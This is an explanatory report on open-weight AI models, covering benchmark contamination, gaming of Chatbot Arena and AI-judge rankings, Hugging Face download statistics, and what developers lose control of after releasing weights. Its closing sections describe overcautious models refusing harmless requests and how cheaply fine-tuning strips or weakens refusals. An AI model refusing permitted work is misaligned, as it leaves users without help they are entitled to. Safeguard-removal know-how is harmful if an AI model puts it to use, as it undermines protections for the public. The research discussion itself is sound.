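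A related check measures how often a model correctly predicts the next five tokens of a test question. In late 2024, the makers of a competing model used it against a fine-tune called Homer, in another discussion titled *FLAG*. Homer's score on the MATH test was 30% higher than before. It predicted the tokens correctly 38.8% of the time on the test questions, compared with 37.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Homer also did slightly better on MATH's official training problems, at 47.2% to 46.4%, so ordinary training on mathematics might explain the difference.

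Li, Fan and colleagues, in *SrDetection* (2026), compare a model with itself. For programming tests, they rewrite each problem without changing its meaning and measure whether the original wording is unusually easy for the model. Their method doesn't need a reference model or a threshold set by hand, the two parts of the leaderboard's test that users had argued about most.

For preference data, searching the dataset itself is still easier, provided that someone has published it. Lambert notes that searches for eight-token matches uncovered the overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, and others such as the overlap between NuminaMath and the MATH test. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports a similar check of the preference data for Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. It found no contamination with GSM8K and 0.61% with TruthfulQA. The highest figure was 2.72%, for PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

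## Optimizing for votes and AI judges

The Open LLM Leaderboard mostly tested whether a model could find the right answer, while other rankings measure which answers people or AI judges prefer. Preference tuning trains a model to win these comparisons, so developers could raise their scores without training on any test questions.

### Three preference rankings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Berkeley group LMSYS started it in 2023, and it later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. It had collected more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

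MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use a language model as the judge, which makes them cheap enough for a developer at home to use after every training run.

| Ranking | Prompts | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | The visitor | A rating based on wins and losses |
| MT-Bench | 80 fixed two-part questions | GPT-4 | Average mark from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 fixed requests | Usually a version of GPT-4 | Share of wins against a baseline model |

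A plain win rate would favour Arena models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns reward scores into preferences in RLHF. Each model gets one score $s$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

The program calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

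### The same taste in training and testing

RLHF and DPO both train a model to give answers that a judge would prefer. If the training labels come from people like the Arena's voters, judging similar prompts, the training objective is nearly the same as the Arena score.

The match can be even closer when the same AI judge labels the training data and scores the test, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr. Searching the training data for test questions would not reveal this overlap, because the training data and the test can reflect the same judge's preferences without sharing any text.

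Such training can improve a model in ways that users value, but the gains may be narrow. The chat model that Cui and colleagues trained with AI feedback improved far more on chat tests than on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Length and formatting

Voters and AI judges both tend to prefer longer answers, and DPO tends to make answers longer. LMSYS measured how much this affected the Arena in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. If $b$ is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, the chance that A wins becomes

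$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(b_A - b_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, divided by their total for that feature and then put on a common scale. Before scaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates the weights $\gamma$ from the votes, and the strengths then show how the models compare when style is equal.

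Length had a weight of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is longer by one unit on the common scale should win about 56% of votes, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points.

The correction moved some models a long way. Several models could share a rank because the data could not separate them.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
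|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

These results are observational. Some long answers are better because they explain the reasoning step by step, and the regression may wrongly count part of that quality as style. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomized trials.

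AlpacaEval similarly corrects for length by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The correction levels off for large differences in length, so it adjusts for an extremely long answer only slightly more than for a very long one. By October 2026, the Arena showed its style-controlled ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

### Llama 4 Maverick

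In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Its announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was different from the Maverick model that people could download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently outside the Arena, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

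The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference, since many models had nearly the same score. Even so, controlling for length and formatting moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so these features probably explain only a small part of its advantage.

LMArena added emojis and tone to the regression to look for other effects. It reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers probably beat them because some visitors had asked a model to insult them. When LMArena controlled for these features, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. A fixed list of corrections can therefore miss new ways that developers find to win votes.

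Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. But readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the weights they could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

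LMArena promised to change its rules. By the following spring, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required companies seeking a pre-release score to confirm in writing that they would release the identical model. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went far beyond one model. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. They analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. From January to March 2025 they also collected battles from the site themselves and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models can answer wrongly, so the counts of models by provider are approximate.

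"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, shortly before Llama 4 came out, and 16 more on the Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could test several variants, see their scores in private and publish only the best, which is best-of-N selection without a public record of the other attempts.

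To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the first gap is chance and the second may be partly chance. A company that publishes only the higher score benefits from both chance and real differences.

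The companies also received very different amounts of data. Whoever runs a model for the Arena on its own servers sees every prompt that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share from the number of battles its models fought:

| Provider or group | Share of Arena data (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4 |
| Google | 19.2 |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7 |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9 |

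OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the Arena's data, about 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. A company's share increased when it tested private variants and when the Arena showed its models more often. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

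LMArena had also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of the others. A model that no longer appears keeps a score based on old prompts, even as the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for instance, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, removing one partway through changed the final order. This shows that removing models can cause ranking errors, but not how large those errors are in LMArena's ranking.

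### Training on Arena data

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of 112%, comes from a separate experiment on whether Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-style prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's 7-billion-parameter base model three times. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128. The runs differed only in the share of examples that were Arena conversations, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

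They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the Arena's developers had selected from the site. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The score more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. The experiment's design cannot show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the topics and how much from a style that GPT-4o rated highly.

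People have misread the result as showing that training on Arena data can double Arena scores, but no visitor to the Arena voted on these models. Reiter makes this mistake in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*.

Repeated prompts could add to the advantage. About 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A company with last month's prompts therefore has a good sample of next month's, even though the Arena has no fixed set of questions.

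### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed most of the criticism. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and does not represent live voting. This is a fair caveat to the 112% figure, although ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation describes models already on both rankings and may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of them.

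The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

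LMArena's estimate is plausible if it covers only luck, since 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points. But voters also like some variants more than others, and those variants keep their advantage when new votes come in. LMArena considered this a benefit, because the Arena had helped the company find its best model. In another post, LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing helps optimize models for millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues saw a risk that companies would optimize for the Arena's particular visitors and prompts instead of general quality. The experimental Maverick supports their concern, although Meta made that case worse by releasing a different model.

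LMArena denied any favouritism. It wrote that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as LMArena's system could handle. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including vision models. But a company with dozens of candidate models gains more from this rule than a university group with one. LMArena also acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

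The dispute over open models' share of battles was largely about which models counted as open. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused the paper of claiming 8.8%, a figure that left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

### Changes up to late 2026

In July 2025, LMArena gave less weight to battles involving models that appeared often, removed many repeated prompts and discarded conversations in which visitors had tried to find out a model's identity, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September it began marking scores based on pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived. This corrects for luck in private testing because the score then depends mainly on the new votes.

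Arena adopted only some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations. The right-hand column describes the rules in a version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* from after April 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Later rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Companies still get results in private and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated number, only the limits of Arena's system |
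| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list |

Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies concerned. It also sells them detailed analyses of votes through a service it launched in September 2025. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, Constantin reports. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena thus earns part of its income from companies whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that payment affects the scores.

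In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and two new biases appeared. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added both effects to its regression in May.

Arena has since added rankings that rely less on taste. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users had to correct a model during a task. The Alignment Index, launched that October, measures how often models take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished.

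### Laboratories and hobbyists

Large companies and hobbyists both tried many versions and promoted the best. A hobbyist's weaker merges usually stayed in the Open LLM Leaderboard's public results, while Meta's 27 variants became known only because outside researchers collected battles and questioned the models. Both groups also published misleading descriptions. A hobbyist's model card could name the wrong base model, and Meta's announcement promoted a score that belonged to different weights.

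Both could afford to tune models to an AI judge's preferences. A hobbyist with an adapter and a few thousand AI-labelled pairs could follow the Zephyr recipe on a smaller scale, including its use of MT-Bench to choose among training runs. Individuals could also use AI judges to test models privately, without anyone else seeing how many versions they tried.

Live human votes were much harder to get. A small team could have done the training in the 112% experiment, because its 166,000 examples were comparable to the roughly 190,000 preference pairs that Zephyr processed over three passes. But small teams lacked a steady supply of recent Arena conversations. They could download the Arena's published samples, including one with 100,000 votes, but these were older and had most repeated prompts removed. A laboratory could collect current prompts by running several models for the site, and could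 afford to build a special version just for the ranking.

The newer rules widen the difference. Until at least April 2026, the Arena's policy allowed any publicly available model on the ranking, including any with downloadable weights. The later version accepts only "first-party foundation models". On a plain reading, this excludes a hobbyist's fine-tune or merge of a company's model.

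## What the communities optimize for

Some people who publish or download open-weight models want one that writes good fiction, some want one that fits on a laptop, and others need one for a language that large companies neglect. Most never compete for a leaderboard rank. The table lists five overlapping groups and what preference tuning can do for each.

| Group | What they reward | Use of preference tuning |
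|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard competitors | Rank | Large: one DPO run could add several points to an average |
| Role-play and fiction users | Style, memory, few refusals | Large for style and refusals, small for memory |
| People who run models locally | Small size and speed | Small: it changes neither |
| Language and domain specialists | Fit to one task | Some, usually after supervised fine-tuning |
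| Repackagers | Downloads | None: they convert finished models |

Evidence about these groups comes mostly from forum posts and download records. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on the Hugging Face Hub between June 2020 and August 2025. Trained annotators also recorded the size, origin and training methods of 2,875 models that had each been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Those models account for about half of all downloads.

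### Competitors and fiction writers

Competitors on the Open LLM Leaderboard relied heavily on merging, but few other people used the merged models. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues annotated, merges received 1.4% of downloads in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Even if all of those merges were text-generation models, they would make up only about 6% of text-generation downloads in 2025.

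People who use models for role-play and fiction care about tone, whether a character stays consistent through a long session, and how rarely the model refuses a dark scene. The original leaderboard tested none of this. The two forum users who defended the flagged model go-bruins-v2.1.1 valued it for fantasy games and humour. Two users are weak evidence about a whole community, but their reasons fit what DPO does well. Good style has no single correct answer, so comparing two passages is a natural way to teach it.

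Download records give a better view of people who make images. After Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, users built libraries of artistic styles for it. One of these, sd-concepts-library, has received 2.8% of all downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted. Two accounts known for image styles, strangerzonehf and alvdansen, together received 6.5% of downloads of models that were less than a year old in August 2025, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's official Qwen account.

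### People who run models at home

Someone who runs a model on a laptop or a gaming computer first needs it to fit in memory. After that, speed matters, because a model that writes one word per second is tiresome to use however well it writes.

Their choices show in downloads, most of which are of small models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about 75% of the downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion received a third. According to Longpre and colleagues, the median model downloaded across the whole Hub had only 326 million parameters in 2023 and 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to about 20 billion because a minority of users downloaded enormous models.

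These figures overstate the preference for small chat models. Many of the smallest models turn text into lists of numbers for searching instead of generating it, and developers release far more small models than large ones. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) compared the ten most popular models in each size class and found that the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion.

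Most local users download quantized models in GGUF, a file format for running them on ordinary computers. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the number of repositories declaring GGUF grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of all model repositories grew by 21.5%. GGUF versions of Qwen alone received about 39.6 million downloads a month. By July, volunteers had converted Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to GGUF, and a few enthusiasts could run it by linking several machines.

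Companies have started to design for these users. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that compresses to less than 20 gigabytes and so fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

### Language and domain specialists

Specialists need a model that does one job, often where no company sees a market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones without a signal. A general ranking would not help anyone choose either model.

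Preference tuning is also less useful for such work. A diagnosis is right or wrong, so a developer can train on correctly labelled photographs and does not need to ask which of two answers someone prefers. Preference tuning helps more when a specialist wants a chatbot that sounds natural in a particular language, if the judge knows that language well.

Download counts understate the importance of these communities. Hugging Face notes that specialist groups often show steady use and reuse even when their totals are modest, and that people tend to use models most in the region where they were developed. Users published about 14,800 scientific models from January to 20 November 2026, up from 6,200 in the same period of 2025, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The number of robotics datasets grew faster, from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991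 in 2025.

### Repackagers

Repackagers convert finished models to run in a particular program or on particular hardware. They usually do no training, and they succeed when their version is the one people download.

Accounts that repackage models can reach a larger audience than the original developer. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community, which supplies files for the desktop program LM Studio, received 16.4% of downloads, while DeepSeek's official account received 9.6%. Together with comfy, which serves users of an image generation program, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, lmstudio-community accounted for more than 22%.

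Longpre and colleagues point out that such a download could also be credited to the original model's developer. In some of their analyses they did this by tracing a model's recorded parents back to the first model. Both choices are valid, since crediting the repackager measures who controls distribution and crediting the original developer measures whose work people rely on.

Repackagers also decide how strongly to compress a model and which versions to offer. When a model disappoints a user, the cause may be the compression rather than the training. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* therefore advises companies to test quantized versions separately from the originals.

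### Money and careers

Companies have commercial reasons to publish models. Nvidia and AMD uploaded the most new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, with more than 200 each. Many were existing models adapted to the companies' own chips, and Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) describes these models as showcases for the hardware. Other companies give away weights and sell hosting, cloud computing or support. Thinking Machines charges customers to fine-tune open-weight models through its Tinker service.

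Reliable figures on what individuals earn are scarce. The best-documented reward is attention, which individuals can still get without a leaderboard. In Hugging Face's spring report, individual users ranked fourth among the sources of new trending models, ahead of many companies. Attention may lead to a job, donations or paid work, but nobody has measured how often.

### From half to 85.6%

In March 2026, Hugging Face wrote that about half of the models on the Hub had fewer than 200 downloads. Its summer report put the share at 85.6%. The two figures almost certainly come from different ways of counting, since interest in the more downloaded models did not collapse within five months.

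The spring figure matches Longpre and colleagues' finding that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had reached 200 downloads by August 2025. The spring figure was therefore already months old when Hugging Face published it.

| | August 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | 1.88 million | 2.96 million |
| Models with at least 200 downloads | 851,000 | about 426,000 |
| Share with fewer than 200 | 55% | 85.6% |

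New models explain part of the difference, since most have had little time to attract users. But even if none of the 1.08 million models added in between had reached 200 downloads, the share below that threshold would have risen only to 71%. Lifetime download totals also cannot fall, so the number of models above the threshold should not have halved unless their owners deleted more than 400,000 of them.

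Longpre and colleagues used internal Hugging Face records that count at most one download per user, model and day. This rule lowers the totals, so by itself it would have put more models below 200, not fewer. A more likely cause is a difference in which files are counted. The Hub's public counter registers only certain files, so a popular repository without them can show few downloads. The internal records may cover more kinds of file, since the study's ten most downloaded repositories include ones named "misc", "dependencies" and "fav_models", which sound like mixed collections rather than single models.

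The download totals also differ greatly. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of all models over five years. The summer report counted 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for just one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences.

Both methods show that downloads are highly concentrated. The summer report found that 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, received 99.2% of downloads. The public counter includes so many repeated requests that this share measures traffic rather than people. The spring report stated that the top 200 models received 49.6% of downloads, but the study by Longpre and colleagues gives that percentage for the 2,875 models that had ever been in a weekly top 200.

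*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) presented the company's fall figures on 30 November 2026. By then the Hub had more than 3 million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to ifeng (凤凰网).

### What downloads and likes leave out

Download counts measure how often people or programs fetch a model's files, whether or not anyone uses the model afterwards. Developers often run automated tests after every change to their code, and these tests may download the same model each time. One popular program for running language models automatically downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

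Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand note that if a company downloads a model once, copies it to thousands of machines and serves millions of customers, this counts as one download. People can also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old in their main analysis, to reduce the effect of old automatic requests. This removes much of the noise, but also some real use of older models, such as downloads by a role-play user who has kept the same favourite for two years.

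Likes measure something different from downloads, because a user likes a model only once, usually around its release. In 2026, only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. None of the 25 most downloaded was released that year, and 13 dated from 2022. The sentence model with 1.55 billion downloads had 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 downloads, compared with one for every 60 for Kimi K3.

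Attention to a new model also fades quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, got more than 13,000 likes in its first month and fewer than 6,000 in the next two. Hugging Face cites research by Choksi and colleagues that puts the average period of engagement with a new model at about six weeks. A developer who wants likes therefore gains more by releasing new models often than by maintaining an old one.

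AI agents now distort the count of new repositories too. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub. Spam is an older problem. Lambert and Brand attribute an unusual jump in June 2024 mostly to spam, even though they excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads.

### Counting derivatives

Qwen has become the most common starting point for derivative models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring report, 151,448 in the summer and more than 170,000 in the fall. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, users added 180 to 210 a day. That is about 8% of the roughly 2,500 new models added to the Hub each day. Google's models came second, with 82,506 derivatives.

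These totals do not measure how many people trained models. According to Hugging Face, the third-largest source is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Many of its uploads are based on Qwen, and anyone who fine-tunes one of them creates another derivative.

Lambert and Brand tried to count adaptations alone. They left out GGUF and MLX copies and considered only derivatives of the language models they tracked. By this stricter count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Mistral led in December 2023 with 57%, and Meta led in August 2024 with 44%.

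A breakdown by type is possible only for a small sample. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used a July 2025 snapshot of the Hub that contains 3.02 million recorded links between parent and derivative models. For parents that generate text, the study gives these numbers:

| Type of link | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 22,928 | 50.8 |
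| Merge | 11,594 | 25.7 |
| Quantized copy | 10,487 | 23.2 |
| Adapter | 97 | 0.2 |

The sample covers only 1.5% of the recorded links and clearly misses most adapters, perhaps because their uploaders rarely fill in the field for the model's task. It also overcounts merges, because merging two models creates two links. The 11,594 links could therefore represent fewer than 6,000 merged models. Even so, merges made up a much larger share of the models people made than of those they downloaded.

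Models trained on example answers and models trained on preference pairs both count as fine-tunes, so the categories omit the distinction that matters most for judging the effect of DPO. Searching model cards for mentions of DPO would help, but many uploaders write very little in them.

### How much of the growth preference tuning caused

Hugging Face's spring report states that unaffiliated developers, meaning individuals without an organisation, rose from 17% to 39% of all downloads, while companies fell from about 70% to 37%. The figures come from the annotated models in the study by Longpre and colleagues, so they describe popular models and not the whole Hub. The same annotations show which training methods grew:

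| Share of downloads (%) | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Quantized models | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Adapters and similar methods | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| RLHF | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Merging | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

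The timing is the strongest argument against a large role for preference tuning. Three quarters of the rise in unaffiliated users' share had happened by 2023, and hobbyists could not use DPO effectively until the autumn of that year. Longpre and colleagues attribute the change to Stable Diffusion and the adapters people made for it. Two individuals known for image tools, Bingsu and lllyasviel, received 10% of all downloads in the study.

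Chat models also make up a small share of downloads. Text generation accounted for 20.3% of downloads of the annotated models in 2025. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found a similar share, 17.6%, in a separate sample. Individuals can use DPO for other kinds of model, but the boom in preference pairs centered on chatbots.

The 4.1% figure for RLHF, a label that presumably includes DPO, is probably too low. The figure for instruction fine-tuning is only 6.5%, even though most popular text generators are chat models that went through it. The annotators must therefore have missed many poorly documented models. But the RLHF figure also includes models that large companies tuned themselves, which aren't evidence of what cheap methods allowed individuals to do.

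Even without DPO, other techniques would have produced many derivatives. Cheap supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, and merging was already popular among users of image models. Quantizing, which grew fastest after 2024, needs no preference data. theCUBE Research reports that repositories associated with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, grew by only about 16% in 2026, less than the Hub as a whole.

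The choice of base model also seems to have mattered more than the choice of training method. Developers moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen, and DPO was available throughout. Each move followed the release of strong new models in sizes they could afford to run and under licences they could accept.

Preference tuning had its clearest effect on the Mistral 7B fine-tunes that filled the leaderboard in the winter of 2023–24. Much of their improvement came from DPO, and many merges used them as parents. Mistral's share of new derivatives also peaked that winter, in December 2023. But Mistral 7B was the best small base model at the time, so the peak alone does not show how many of those derivatives people would have made without preference tuning.

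The indirect effect of preference tuning is larger and harder to measure. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 Instruct, so anyone who downloads a compressed copy of that model gets a preference-tuned model, although neither they nor the repackager handled any preference data.

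## What a developer can control after releasing weights

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a developer who publishes the weights loses these controls permanently. Hugging Face can take down a copy and the law can assign duties, but neither changes how a downloaded model behaves, which depends on how the developer trained it and what later users do to it.

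### Why refusals are easy to lose

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, with example refusals or preference pairs in which the refusal is the chosen answer. By then, pretraining has given the model the knowledge it is supposed to withhold. Yu and colleagues found in their work on merging that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights very little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Further fine-tuning can change the refusal behavior again.

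Anyone who has the weights also has the advantage of acting second. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer settles on the safety training once, before release, while an attacker can study the result and then decide how long to train. People can remove refusals deliberately and cheaply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the cost at tens of dollars, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with roughly 700 billion parameters.

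### When harmless tuning weakens refusals

Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful data. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are. For each model and type of tuning, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, as long as the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

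Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Because Hossain and colleagues kept the worst of 40 results each time, a hobbyist who tunes the same model once would probably do less damage.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even adapter training on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems from the Open LLM Leaderboard, substantially weakened the safety behaviour of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. The paper also offers a training method that preserves refusals better, but it only helps if the person tuning the model chooses to use it.

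*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies models that supervised training or DPO had taught to refuse almost every harmful request in a test set. The researchers fine-tuned these models on data that contained neither harmful material nor refusals. They propose that this fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. That would explain why refusals disappear so easily and why developers can restore them.

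These experiments used supervised training, so they don't show whether preference pairs without safety examples have the same effect. Some loss of safety behavior seems likely, because most chosen answers in a general preference dataset comply with the request, and DPO compares the model with its reference only on the training prompts. But DPO also uses much lower learning rates than supervised training, which should limit the loss.

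Zephyr wrote a scam message on request after training on UltraFeedback, but its base model had never learned to refuse, so this doesn't show whether the training weakens existing refusals. Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall after DPO, but they used pairs meant to teach refusals. A direct test would run DPO with UltraFeedback on a model that already refuses reliably and count its refusals before and after.

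### Why people want fewer refusals

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to the training examples. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests also learns to react to harmless cues in them. It might then decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because "kill" was common in those requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a refusal statement and the reason for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

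Writers of fiction have a similar complaint, since a convincing villain has to say threatening things. Researchers need models that answer, because refusals hide what a model can do. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on one test of dangerous biology because it refused to answer. People who defend computer systems have to look for the same flaws that attackers look for.

Most of these complaints are arguments for more accurate refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a training method that improves the balance between resisting misuse and answering harmless questions. Autonomy is a different kind of reason because it concerns who decides what a model may do. Better refusals would not satisfy someone who objects to the developer making that decision. Vonk values local models because no company can take them away, reprice them or quietly change them, but acknowledges that a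 dangerous model can't be recalled for the same reason.

### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

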